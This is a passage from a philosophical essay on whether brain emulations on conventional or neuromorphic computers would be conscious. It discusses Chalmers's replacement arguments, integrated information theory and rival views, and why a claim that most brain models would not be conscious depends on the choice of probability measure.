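Chalmers therefore gives a second argument. He supposes that the person sees red and the isomorph sees blue, and divides the replacement into ten stages, each involving a tenth of the system. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them, so at least one stage must change the experience noticeably. He then imagines installing the silicon circuit for that stage in the person's head as a backup, with a switch that determines whether the neurons or the chips send signals to the rest of the brain. When someone flips the switch, the apple on the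 desk stops looking red to the person and looks blue, or some other noticeably different colour, until the switch is flipped back.

The rest of the brain receives the same signals in both positions, so the person doesn't hesitate, exclaim or form the thought that something has changed. The colours "dance" before someone who is looking straight at them and notices nothing. Chalmers considers this even less credible than Joe's condition, and he uses the same set-up against the possibility that silicon has no experience at all. (According to Mogensen, he has since changed his mind and now regards the fading argument as the stronger of the two.)

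The stages must be small, because a switch that replaced half the brain might create a new person, and nobody would expect a new person to notice a change. With ten stages, though, the argument cannot rule out a very slight difference, such as one between two close shades of dark red, because ten unnoticeable steps could add up to it. Chalmers thinks even this is unlikely, because colour experience probably depends mostly on a small part of the visual cortex, which a single stage could replace.

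The molecules in a brain change constantly while its neurons go on doing the same jobs. He also argues that if experience depended on such details, everyone's experience of colour might already be changing back and forth without their noticing. People assume that this isn't happening because they think they would notice, but anyone who accepts dancing qualia has given up that assumption.

### The threshold in model space

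Suppose that the principle is true and that the level of neurons is fine enough. A model then has the same experience as the brain if the states of its parts depend on one another as the states of the neurons do. Finer models meet this condition too, because an accurate model of the brain's molecules contains the organization of its neurons. The time step, the programming method and the hardware matter only if they disturb these dependencies. There is therefore a threshold of detail, and every accurate model at least that detailed has the brain's experience. The principle gives only a sufficient condition for having that experience, so a model too coarse to meet it might have a different experience or none.

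The successful models form a large class, though they need not be a majority. If a model must reach one of the top two grades on each of the seven dimensions that Zanichelli and colleagues use, 128 (2⁷) of the 12,288 combinations would succeed, or about 1 per cent. If the 81 combinations of numerical method, noise treatment, program and hardware all preserve the brain's organization, the number of successes rises to 10,368, but the percentage stays the same.

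On this view, however, the makers of an upload do not have to guess which details matter. When in doubt, they can include a detail, since accurate extra detail never does harm. The main obstacle is that the resources needed rise steeply as the model gets more detailed. The extra detail must also be accurate, because a molecular model with the wrong constants could be a worse copy than a good model of neurons.

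Strictly, the principle covers only exact isomorphs, and no real emulation would be one. Chalmers still expects a "good enough" simulation to be conscious, which requires the further premise that a small error in the organization makes only a small difference to experience. His objection to sudden disappearance partly supports this premise, because if the laws linking brains to experience contain no jumps, a slightly inaccurate copy should not lose all experience at once.

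The class might also contain no computers. Mogensen points out that the principle would be true even if only neurons, glia and the like could have a brain's functional organization, a possibility the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao have raised. Chalmers accepts that silicon isomorphs would be impossible if neurons did something that no computer could calculate, though he sees little evidence that they do.

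### From separate chips to one memory

The replacement ends with a brain made of chips, each a separate object connected to its neighbours. In an upload on an ordinary computer, the "neurons" would instead be entries in memory, and a processor would read some entries, calculate and write new values. Someone could accept that the silicon brain is conscious and still deny that the program is.

Chalmers extends the series to cover this case. In one version, a tiny device attaches itself to each neuron, learns to imitate it, takes its place and hands the calculation over to a computer by radio. In the 1995 paper, homunculi replace the neurons, and then one homunculus takes over the work of two, keeping a written record of each component's state. This repeats until a single homunculus does everything with a pile of paper. Chalmers thinks the system as a whole would have the experiences, not the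 homunculus, which only carries influences from one record to another. If the experiences disappeared while the homunculi were being reduced to one, either suddenly or by fading, the person would still report having them.

The written records must still depend on one another as the neurons did. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) describe a case in which this may fail. They imagine recording all the spikes in a person's brain during an experience and later playing them back into the same neurons, and they ask whether the experience would return. *Minds and Material Composition* describes a similar case, in which a master computer controls the neurons like puppets. In the puppet case, the neurons fire in the right order but don't make one another fire. If one failed, the others would still fire on schedule. Organizational invariance gives no reason to think such a system is conscious. A program that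 calculates each neuron's state from the others comes closer to preserving the dependence between neurons, because a change to one entry in memory changes what the processor writes in the others.

A critic could reply that entries in a memory affect one another only in a thin sense. Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, claims that a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with its target, while a duplicate also has the same relevant measurable properties and is governed by the same relevant causal processes. On Chalmers's account of implementation, the entries can count as components. He also has an answer that does not rely on that account. Moving the neurons into one memory leaves the person's reports unchanged, so anyone who thinks that experience ends there must accept that the person loses it without ever noticing. The replacement story therefore bears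 on ordinary computers only if it is absurd to suppose that someone could fail to notice such a loss.

A single worker would also be extremely slow. Izhikevich's 2005 network ran about four million times slower than a brain, and nobody could connect such a slow circuit to a living brain and flip a switch. Chalmers suggests running the experiment on a slowed-down version of the whole system instead. The change of speed might itself alter experience, a possibility he considers arbitrary but cannot exclude.

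He also compares consciousness with computing. A simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends only on organization. The comparison shows what follows from organizational invariance but gives no further reason to believe it, since Searle would say that consciousness is like wetness.

### Behaviour as the standard of detail

Chalmers's "fine enough" means fine enough to determine behaviour, and it isn't obvious that this much detail also determines experience. A machine could have just one component, with a separate state for every possible state of a whole brain, and a table giving the next state and the output for each state and input. This organization completely determines behaviour, so it meets the standard as worded. A brain treated as one large component has the same organization. But nothing in the machine corresponds to a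 neuron, or even to the division between sight and hearing. Functionalists who think that the method of a computation matters would not want to call the machine conscious on these grounds.

A defender can drop the behavioural standard and use the replacement arguments to decide how detailed the model must be. These arguments apply to whatever parts one replaces. If the parts are neurons, the arguments support the claim that a neuron's internal chemistry matters only through its effects on other cells. But one could also replace the whole visual cortex with a circuit that produces the same outputs by a different method. The rest of the brain would work as before, so the same reasoning seems to show that the method inside the visual cortex doesn't matter either. Replacing every other region in the same way could produce a very coarse model.

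However, the reasoning is weaker for large parts. Chalmers could tell Searle that Joe had no new thoughts because nothing in Joe's functioning had changed. When a new method runs inside a large region, the region's functioning has changed, and it might contain a different perception or belief that never affects its outputs. A single neuron seems too small to contain either. The arguments therefore give much stronger support to a model that copies each neuron's responses than to one that copies only the responses of whole regions.

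The remaining possibility is a chemical that dulls pleasure without affecting any neuron's firing. A defender would say that if the chemical changes what the person thinks or does, it belongs to the functional organization and a faithful model must include it. If it changes neither, someone could add it halfway through a person's favourite meal, and the pleasure would fade without the person having any thought about it. Chalmers considers this as absurd as dancing colours, but his reply depends on his assumption that people notice such changes.

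### Can someone be so wrong about their own experience?

Chalmers accepts that people can be badly wrong about their experience. Some blind people, for example, have Anton syndrome and insist that they can see. He sets such cases aside because these patients' ways of forming beliefs are impaired, whereas Joe's work as well as anyone's. Mogensen reports Block's objection that Joe's introspection has gone completely wrong, which looks like an impairment. Insisting that Joe must be healthy because he functions like a healthy person assumes that health depends only on functioning.

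In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel (2024) questions whether the argument could persuade anyone still undecided about whether Robot is conscious. Such a reader cannot rely on Robot's reports, and Joe says the same things for the same functional reasons. The reader could start by trusting the human's reports and extend that trust along the series toward Robot, or start by distrusting Robot's reports and extend that distrust toward the human. The thought experiment doesn't show which is right, or how far to extend the trust or distrust.

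Schwitzgebel also explains how Joe could be mistaken. Suppose, as a simplification, that a biological "introspection module" gets its information about colour experience from signals sent by the visual areas. If silicon visual areas produce no experience but send the usual signals, the module will still report vivid red. Similarly, someone who looks at a red tree through a device that turns its light green will call the tree green, however good their eyesight. Schwitzgebel accepts something like Chalmers's conclusion for other reasons, but he thinks this argument should not sway someone who is undecided.

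This objection seems correct, and it also applies to experiments. Chalmers expects that if someone installed the switch in his head, he would report a constant shade of red, and that this evidence would be hard to dispute. But his opponents predict the same report, so the report would favour neither side. His forecast that most people will stop doubting once their friends have partly silicon brains is more plausible, but it concerns only what people will believe.

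A commenter on Mogensen's forum post offers defenders a better reply. A brain and its simulation would form the same beliefs about their own experience. If only the brain were conscious, it would be a surprising coincidence that its beliefs were true, because the same processing would have produced them even without consciousness. This reply has force, but a biological theorist can partly answer it. A good fake coin can work in a vending machine, but when someone uses a genuine coin, the genuine coin makes the machine work. Similarly, if experience is a kind of neural activity, it causes people's beliefs about it, even if something else could have caused the same beliefs in silicon.

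Mogensen uses a view of this kind to avoid both sudden and fading loss. Imagine a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it with gold, a speck at a time. At some stage there is no definite answer to whether it is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else. Now suppose that an experience is a particular brain-wide pattern of neural activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it counts as *brain* activity. On this account, Joe never has a faded experience to be wrong about. It is indeterminate whether he has the original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other. (Nick Bostrom has suggested instead that Joe has the same experience in a smaller quantity.)

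This requires borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. Mogensen answers that life developed gradually from single cells to humans, so a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious life would be incredible. His account also requires a form of holism. If a surgeon replaced only the neurons for vision, one might expect Joe to keep his hearing and lose his sight without realising it, and he would again be massively mistaken about his own experience. Mogensen therefore supposes that the neurons for hearing produce experience only as part of the whole pattern, so Joe could not lose his sight and keep his hearing. Both assumptions are controversial, but they fit well with the view that consciousness is a biological process. Someone with that view can accept that every replacement leaves behaviour unchanged and still deny that the silicon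 brain feels anything.

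## The view that no model on a conventional computer would be conscious

According to several theories, a conventional computer works in the wrong way to have experiences, so a better model of the brain would not make the simulation conscious. A conventional, or stored-program, computer keeps its program and data in memory, and its processor fetches instructions, carries them out and writes back the results. Some of these theories do not rule out consciousness in other kinds of silicon hardware.

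The earlier count of 995,328 ways to simulate a brain included three kinds of hardware. If only one of the three has what consciousness requires, 663,552 of the combinations would not produce consciousness, whatever else the modeller chooses. If none of the three has it, none of the combinations would produce consciousness.

### Integrated information theory

The most detailed of these views is integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, start from experience and ask what a physical system would need to have it. They claim that every experience exists for the one who has it, has a structure, differs in specific ways from other possible experiences, is unified and has definite borders. They then look for a physical counterpart of each feature. They accept that their list of features may be incomplete and that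 nobody has proved these counterparts to be the only possible ones.

The central idea is cause–effect power. The parts of a conscious system must make a difference to one another's states, and one measures this by putting the system into each of its possible states and recording what follows. Tononi and Koch give an example with three logic gates. Gate C comes on when exactly one of gates A and B was on a moment earlier. If C is off now, A and B must have been both on or both off, which rules out two of their four possible combinations. C also feeds into B, which comes on only if all its inputs were on, so B will be off next. C therefore constrains both the past and the future of the system, even though it is off.

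To test whether the parts form a single system, one cuts connections between them and measures how much of this constraint disappears. For instance, if random noise replaces the signal from A to C, C being off no longer provides any information about A or B. The system's integrated information is the amount lost at the cut that removes the least constraint. If some cut removes none, the parts belong to separate systems.

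A rule of exclusion gives a conscious system definite borders. Among overlapping sets of parts, only the set with the most integrated information is conscious, and Tononi and Koch call such a set a complex. The same rule selects the grain, so if groups of neurons have more integrated information than single neurons or molecules, experience belongs to the groups. Someone modelling a human brain would want to know which grain that is, but nobody can calculate it precisely for any realistic system.

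According to the theory, experience depends on what the parts of a system could do to one another, not just on what they are doing. Tononi and Koch conclude that a silent neuron contributes to experience if it could have fired, but not if a drug prevents it from firing, even though it is silent in both cases.

Two systems can therefore do the same thing but differ in experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three systems, each made of three on–off units. Any of the systems could work a tollbooth that opens its gate after eight coins. All three give the same outputs for the same inputs, and their overall states go through the same eight-step cycle. Campero and colleagues note that all three also start with no unit on, then only the first, then only the second.

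The systems differ in their wiring. Two of them each form a single complex with the same integrated information, 2 ibits (the theory's own unit). But Φ, which in this version of the theory measures the richness of the whole cause–effect structure, is 21.01 ibits for one and 3.64 for the other. In the remaining system, unit A affects B and C, but neither affects A. That system splits into two small complexes, so according to the theory the whole is not conscious.

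None of this contradicts Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, which requires the individual parts of two systems to depend on one another in the same way. The three coin counters do not meet that requirement. A supporter of IIT could agree with Chalmers that a brain with a separate chip for every neuron, connected as the neurons were, would be conscious. They would disagree about whether it would still be conscious if a single processor did the work of all the chips.

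### A four-gate system and its simulator

Tononi and Koch think that even a simulation of the biophysics of every relevant neuron would not have our experiences. They compare it with a simulated star, which does not bend space-time around the computer. The comparison only illustrates their position, since a functionalist thinks that consciousness, unlike gravity, can be produced by simulating it. They argue that one should look for complexes among the computer's physical components, such as its transistors, and suspect that one would find a great many tiny complexes and no large one. A logic gate has few inputs and outputs, whereas a human brain has about 10,000 synapses for each neuron.

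In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues examined this suspicion through a worked example. They applied the rules of IIT to a small system of on–off units and to a basic stored-program computer that simulates it with full functional equivalence. The small system has four logic gates, P, Q, R and S. The computer has 117, according to a summary of the case in *Only what exists can cause* (2022), an essay on free will that has since been revised.

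The four gates form one complex. The computer as a whole has integrated information of zero, because dividing it removes no cause–effect power, but its memory registers, its clock and some other parts form small complexes. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to assess consciousness in machines, gives the values as 391.25 ibits for the four gates and less than 6 for the computer's fragments. The computer is 29 times larger than the four gates but has far less of what IIT identifies with experience.

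The fragments also stay the same whichever system the computer simulates. If IIT is right, replacing a model of a brain with a model of the weather would make no important difference to what, if anything, the machine experiences. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a critique of the theory's hostility to functionalism, also notes that the theory implies the program is irrelevant, even if it simulates a human brain flawlessly.

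It is less clear how far the case generalises. Four gates have 16 possible states, 117 gates have about 1.7 × 10³⁵, and a computer able to run a brain would have far more. According to *Only what exists can cause*, the conclusion does not depend on the size of either system, though the essay excludes quantum computers and fully neuromorphic ones, whose circuits imitate the layout of a nervous system. It attributes the result to the loose connections between memory, clock and processor, which are found in most computers in use. A graphics processor, with thousands of units working in parallel, has a different design and would need a separate analysis.

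The demonstration also assumes IIT. It shows that anyone who accepts the theory should expect a conventional upload to lack the original person's experience, but a convinced functionalist could treat this as a reason to reject the theory. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), which defends the use of such small examples, concedes that the outcome of the dispute will depend on how well each theory explains consciousness in humans.

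### Evidence from human brains

IIT has had some success with human brains. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose nearly all of it become unsteady and slur their speech without complaining that their consciousness has diminished. Tononi and Koch attribute this to the cerebellum's structure of small modules that work largely independently. The theory also led researchers to send magnetic pulses through people's skulls and record the cortex's response. In conscious people the response is widespread and varied, but in deep sleep or under general anaesthesia it stays local or becomes stereotyped. The researchers devised an index of how hard the response is to compress, and by 2015 it had been high in every conscious person they had tested.

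These results support a link between consciousness and integration in brains. They are weak evidence about whether a computer could be conscious, because the index measures a pattern of electrical activity and not the cause–effect structure behind it. An accurate simulation of a conscious brain would respond to a simulated pulse with the same complex pattern. The recordings therefore fit equally well with the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness.

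The theory also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. Tononi and Koch predict that if someone gradually weakened the roughly 200 million nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain, at some point a minimal further change would split one mind into two. Chalmers rejected the idea that experience could suddenly disappear, partly because no known fundamental law contains such a jump, but IIT is a proposed law that does.

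Something similar should happen if engineers merged the chips of a silicon brain into one processor a few at a time. At some stage the large complex would break up, while the person went on describing vivid colours. Chalmers considers this absurd, but a supporter of IIT accepts it. No report could then reveal the loss of experience, and critics raise a general version of this difficulty, called the unfolding argument.

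Tononi and Koch suggest testing the theory by connecting a small brain-like circuit to a person's main complex and asking the person whether their experience changes. This test has the same problem as Chalmers's switch, because both theories predict that the person will report no change if the rest of the brain receives its usual signals.

### Does the hardware resemble a brain?

One can doubt that an upload on a conventional computer would be conscious without accepting IIT. Beisbart (2014), in *Are We Sims?*, grants for the sake of argument that consciousness depends on structure, not material, but denies that a computer simulating a brain has the right structure. He is responding to Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which requires that computers simulating people have experiences. Bostrom argued that if advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of people, most human-like experiences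 belong to simulated people, and we are probably among them.

Beisbart first works out what an accurate simulation guarantees. Suppose the computer prints a line of numbers for each moment of simulated time. One can pair each hardware state h with the line the computer is about to print, and each line with the brain states it describes. Let m(h) be the set of brain states paired with h in this way. If the simulation is accurate, then whenever the hardware goes from h₁ to h₂, the brain goes from a state in m(h₁) to a state in m(h₂). Because of this similarity, scientists can learn about a brain by running the program.

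However, the pairing connects only whole states of the computer with whole states of the brain. It need not connect a neuron with any particular piece of hardware, because a computer may store the same variable in different places at different times. An engineer could assign each neuron a permanent place in memory, but Beisbart thinks the causes would still differ. A real neuron's next state depends on the thousands of cells that send it signals. In the computer, the new value in a register may come from adding the contents of one other register, and stored instructions, which have no counterpart in the brain, determine which registers are used.

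Beisbart adds a dilemma. Someone might claim that the computer is conscious whenever its state is in C, the set of hardware states that the pairing matches with conscious brain states. The members of C have no simple physical feature in common, so Beisbart compares membership in C with being "grue", a colour invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Scientists do not expect laws of nature to mention such properties.

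The alternative is that only the computer's natural physical properties determine whether it is conscious. Beisbart sees no qualitative difference in those properties between a computer that simulates a brain and one that simulates a galaxy. On this view, either both are conscious or neither is, and the brain model makes no difference.

The dilemma is weaker than the argument about causes. The hardware states in which a chess computer is about to castle may also have no simple physical feature in common, but the difference between castling and resigning is not artificial, since it reliably affects what the machine does next. A functionalist can say the same of C. Beisbart does show that accuracy alone is not enough. A defender of uploads must also argue that entries in a memory count as parts of a system in the way neurons do. Chalmers claims this, and Beisbart rejects it on the grounds that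 the entries are not the computer's natural parts.

### Rhythms and living tissue

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith points to another difference between brains and ordinary computers. Neurons send signals to particular cells, but the activity of large populations of neurons also rises and falls together in rhythms. A computer can calculate such a rhythm without anything in it oscillating that way. Godfrey-Smith thinks these large-scale dynamics are plausibly part of what makes a brain conscious, and an ordinary computer would lack them even if it simulated every spike correctly.

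A modeller can include any effect that the rhythms have on the firing of neurons. That would improve the model but not answer the objection, which is about the physical rhythm itself. The disagreement is much like the one over fading qualia. If a rhythm matters apart from its effects on firing, someone could lose the rhythm while their neurons fired as before, and never report that anything was missing.

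Eric Mandelbaum favours a biological theory of consciousness. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* defines biological naturalism as the claim that consciousness requires an organic, living substrate. The neuroscientist Anil Seth explores this possibility in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Such views are stricter than IIT, which requires a certain causal structure but no living tissue.

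The obvious evidence for a biological theory is that every undisputed case of consciousness involves a living animal. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Everything that could play chess was also alive until the twentieth century, yet playing chess does not require life. The undisputed cases also share many other features, including highly connected networks and the computations those networks perform. Anaesthetics remove consciousness by acting on the molecules of neurons, but they also change how the neurons fire, so their effect does not show which of the two matters. Supporting a biological theory over its rivals would require a case in which the biology changed while the organization stayed the same. The person's reports would then stay the same too, so they could not show whether consciousness had changed.

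### Computation as a description

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that the case against conscious software does not have to wait for such evidence. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), he argues that computational functionalism rests on a mistake about what computation is. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Physical processes are continuous. A voltage, for example, can take any value within a range.
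2. A computation uses a finite set of symbols, such as 0 and 1.
3. Physical states become symbols only when someone decides which states count as which symbol.
4. Only an active agent that already has experiences can make this decision.
5. Computation is therefore a description that presupposes experience, and carrying out a computation cannot be what produces experience.

Lerchner calls the agent in the fourth step a mapmaker. He distinguishes simulation from instantiation. In a simulation of pain, one voltage changes another because of its electrical properties, not because it stands for pain. In an instantiation, the system's physical make-up constitutes the pain, and the pain itself has causal effects. On this account, better software can improve a simulation but never turn it into an instantiation.

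Lerchner considers this argument stronger than an appeal to biology, which he calls an empirical position that does not address the logical error. He also thinks it lets us judge whether AI is conscious without a complete theory of consciousness. His argument does not require a conscious being to be alive. He allows that an artificial system could be conscious, but only because of its physical constitution.

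His third step is open to question. A logic gate gives almost the same output for any input voltage within a certain band. Engineers chose the bands and called one of them "1", so the names depend on a mapmaker. But once they have built the circuit, it sorts voltages into two groups even if nobody interprets them. Whether such facts settle which computation a machine is running is a larger problem that doesn't concern only Lerchner.

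*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) develops an answer along these lines. It replaces the observer's map with structure that a system has independently of any observer. Part of the test is to intervene on the system's components and see whether they respond in stable and characteristic ways. A system that reproduces the right sequence of states but responds wrongly to intervention does not qualify.

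The paper applies this to a simulated chloroplast, the part of a plant cell that carries out photosynthesis. If one changes the light, temperature or chemistry around a graphics processor running the simulation, the processor's components do not respond as a chloroplast would. Photosynthesis depends on the chloroplast's chemistry, so the simulation does not photosynthesise. Consciousness might also depend on the underlying chemistry, or it might depend on a coarser pattern of causes and effects that a digital machine could have.

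This answer defends the idea that a computation could be enough for consciousness, but it doesn't show that an upload would be conscious. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* leaves open whether digital systems can have the required structure at the level of detail that matters for consciousness. One can therefore reject Lerchner's claim about mapmakers and still agree with him that no model on a conventional computer would be conscious.

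Lerchner's argument also has a gap at the end. If computation is only a description, then being describable as running a certain program does not make a computer conscious. But the computer could still be conscious because of its physical events. Different programs cause different electrical events, and the argument does not rule out that some of these constitute experience. To rule this out, Lerchner would have to show that a computer has the wrong physical constitution for consciousness, which would take at least part of the theory of consciousness that he hoped to do without.

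Other replies are less effective. The post *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, on the forum LessWrong, praises some of Lerchner's concepts but calls the impossibility of conscious machines absurd, arguing that nothing is magical about biological brains. Lerchner could agree that brains are not magical, since he does not restrict consciousness to them.

### Would the missing experience show?

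IIT and Lerchner both allow that a computer could imitate a person perfectly without having the person's experience. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a broader attack on computationalism, accepts that language models can reason, compose and translate impressively, but concludes that some human capabilities are impossible in principle for any system that only manipulates symbols. It ties human capabilities to a living body that maintains itself through metabolism, and suggests that consciousness may contribute something of its own to action.

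This makes the view easier to test. If consciousness moves a person's neurons in ways that no program can calculate, even the best model will eventually predict the wrong spikes. If an upload on an ordinary computer kept all the person's abilities, that would be strong evidence against the claim. No existing simulation comes close to providing that test, and defenders of the metabolic view could still say that the upload behaves correctly but feels nothing.

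Kleiner, at the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, presents a related idea as a theorem, concluding that if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems on contemporary chips cannot be conscious. Consciousness is dynamically relevant if, according to one's theory of consciousness, it affects how a system's states change over time. The proof relies on the way engineers design and test chips to ensure that their states follow the specified logic, which prevents anything else from influencing those states.

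The theorem has most force against people who think consciousness is an additional influence on matter. A functionalist thinks consciousness makes a difference because it is part of the process the chip carries out. On that view, a chip can follow its specification without excluding consciousness. The theorem's conclusion also concerns verified chips in general, so if it holds, it applies to a brain made of such chips as well as to a program in one memory. In this respect it is more restrictive than IIT.

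### Which machines might do

Most of these views allow for some kind of artificial mind. The best-known candidate is neuromorphic hardware. According to *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of IIT, Tononi and Koch have claimed that an electronic device with connectivity and dynamics like the brain's would be conscious, but a human-equivalent emulation on a conventional computer would not. Chandaria and colleagues also take IIT to imply that a chip with the brain's causal structure would be conscious. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel describes the theory as potentially very liberal about machine consciousness, since engineers could design systems with as much integrated information as they liked.

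However, a chip sold as "neuromorphic" might not meet IIT's requirement that the physical parts affect one another as the neurons did. In some of these chips, one circuit updates many model neurons in turn, and the spikes travel as digital messages along shared wires. Under IIT, such a chip might break up into fragments much as an ordinary computer does.

The views differ about this hardware because they require a duplicate, in Brinz's sense, to share different properties of the brain. An electronic network could be a duplicate if only the connections and their effects matter. If metabolism matters, the same network is just another simulation, and a duplicate would have to be a living thing, whether grown or built.

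| View | What the machine must have | What might qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Tononi and Koch | One large complex of parts that affect one another | Neuromorphic hardware with a physical part for each neuron |
| Beisbart | Parts that interact as neurons do | Special brain-like hardware, which he leaves out of his argument |
| Godfrey-Smith | Large-scale dynamics like the brain's | A machine that physically has those dynamics |
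| Lerchner | The right physical constitution, so far unspecified | A physical duplicate, living or not |
| Kleiner | States that consciousness can influence | Hardware not designed to exclude that influence |
| Biological naturalism | An organic, living substrate | Living tissue, perhaps grown artificially |

A modeller who cannot decide between these views can still compare the options. Chandaria and colleagues distinguish five levels on which consciousness might depend: behaviour, computation, internal causal structure, the organism, and the organism together with its environment. They estimate the chance that a system is conscious by averaging over the levels, giving more weight to those that seem more likely to be the one that matters.

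Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a 40 per cent probability to the view that consciousness depends on computation, 30 per cent to the view that it depends on internal causal structure, and 30 per cent to the view that it requires a living organism. For this person, a program that performs the right computation but meets neither of the other requirements would have a 40 per cent chance of being conscious. A true neuromorphic duplicate of the same model would also have the right causal structure, so its chance would be 70 per cent. Moving the model to neuromorphic hardware would therefore raise the chance of consciousness more than adding detail to a program that already performs the right computation.

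## What "most models" can mean

The claim that most models of a brain would not be conscious compares the number of models that would be conscious with the number that would not. Simple counting doesn't work here, because there are infinitely many possible models unless someone sets a maximum program length, and some settings, such as the time step, vary continuously. The comparison therefore requires a measure, which is a rule for weighting sets of models. Several measures seem reasonable, and the conscious models can be a tiny minority under one and a large majority under another.

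### Infinitely many programs

Any program is a finite string of symbols, so one could in principle list every program, shortest first, and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Standard probability theory does not allow every program on this list to have the same probability, even though that seems fairest. Wenmackers explains why in *Uniform probability in cosmology* (2023). The probabilities must be real numbers, none of them negative, that add up to 1. If every program had the same probability above zero, however small, the total would be infinite. If every program had probability zero, the total would be zero.

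Each solution gives up an assumption. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti dropped the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate outcomes must add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Every program can then have probability zero, even though one of them is certain to come up. Wenmackers and others have used infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. One can also keep the standard theory and give the programs unequal weights, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Measures that favour simple programs work this way.

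If we go down the list and record what share of the programs so far are conscious, the result depends on the order of the list. The physicist Alan Guth's *Eternal inflation and its implications* illustrates this with whole numbers, because cosmologists have the same difficulty when they ask what share of infinitely many universes have some property. In the usual order, half the numbers are odd. In the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, every number still appears exactly once, but two-thirds of the list is odd. Similarly, if there are infinitely many conscious models and infinitely many others, one list could alternate between them and another could put 99 unconscious models before each conscious one. Both lists could continue forever, and the conscious share would be a half in the first and 1 per cent in the second.

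Whole numbers have a customary order, but the order of programs by length depends on the programming language. Even with a customary order, there may be no definite share of numbers that have a given property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* gives the example of numbers with an odd number of digits. They make up about 10 per cent of the numbers up to 100, about 90 per cent of those up to 1,000 and about 10 per cent of those up to 10,000, and the share never approaches a single value as the range grows.

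### The trouble with counting programs

Whether a program eventually stops or runs for ever is a much clearer property than consciousness, but asking what share of programs stop raises the same problems. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov studied a type of Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Their tape has an end, and as programs get larger, the share that make the machine run off it approaches 100 per cent. So almost all programs stop if running off the tape counts as stopping, and almost none do if it doesn't.

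That result depends on an unusual feature of the machine. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) considers programming languages in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. It proves that in such a language, the share of programs up to a given length that stop does not approach a single value as the length increases.

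Anyone can also lengthen a program without changing what it computes. ProofWiki's *Infinitely Many Programs for URM Computable Function* does this by adding lines at the start that copy the contents of one memory register back into itself, then renumbering the program's jumps to allow for them. Any number of these lines can be added because they do nothing.

Even a limit on length does not remove this problem. Suppose someone counts files of exactly 1,000 bits and the computer ignores everything after an end mark. A conscious model that needs 910 bits leaves 90 idle bits, so it appears in 2⁹⁰ files, while an unconscious model that needs 900 bits leaves 100 idle bits and appears in 2¹⁰⁰ files. The unconscious model accounts for 1,024 times as many files, and the conscious share is about 0.1 per cent, although there are only two models. If the two lengths were swapped, the conscious share would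 be about 99.9 per cent.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin noted that different programs can make a Turing machine behave in the same way, so part of the information in a program is redundant. Counting all programs that behave alike as one model would group bubble sort with merge sort, even though they use different methods, and many functionalists think that a difference in method could matter to consciousness. Grouping the programs properly would require knowing which differences matter, which is the point in dispute.

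For some restricted types of program, the shares do settle. The computer scientist William Langdon proved this for linear programs, which are plain sequences of instructions. As they get longer, the mix of functions they compute approaches a limit. Most of those functions are constants, which give the same output whatever the input. A program that computes a constant is not a model of a brain. It would therefore be easy to show that most *programs* are not conscious, but that would not show whether uploads are. The argument concerns models of a brain, so it also needs a rule for how bad a model can be before it no longer counts as one.

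### One time step, three answers

A setting that varies within a finite range can have a uniform distribution, but the modeller must choose among several. Suppose a modeller considers time steps between 0.01 and 1 millisecond, and only steps of up to 0.1 milliseconds are adequate for consciousness. The share of adequate steps then depends on which quantity the modeller distributes uniformly.

| Evenly weighted quantity | Calculation | Adequate share |
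|---|---|---|
| Length of the step | (0.1 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) | About 9% |
| Logarithm of the length | (log 0.1 − log 0.01) / (log 1 − log 0.01) | 50% |
| Number of steps per millisecond | (100 − 10) / (100 − 1) | About 91% |

All three are reasonable, because the length is the number a programmer types in, the logarithm counts every tenfold change equally, and the number of steps determines how much computing the model needs. Nothing about the models or their consciousness differs between the rows. The share also depends on the limits of the range. If the modeller also considered steps of up to 10 milliseconds, the logarithmic share would drop from a half to a third.

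The disagreement grows with the number of settings. If ten independent settings all had the same range and the same adequate part, the share of models with all ten adequate would be about 4 in 100 billion by length, 1 in 1,024 by logarithm and 39 per cent by the inverse.

This is a version of Bertrand's paradox, which the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains it with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The principle of indifference gives alternatives equal probability when there is no known reason to favour any of them. Applied to side length, it gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube's side is at most half a foot. The same cubes have faces of at most a quarter of a square foot and volumes of at most an eighth of a cubic foot, so applying the principle to face area gives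 1/4, and applying it to volume gives 1/8.

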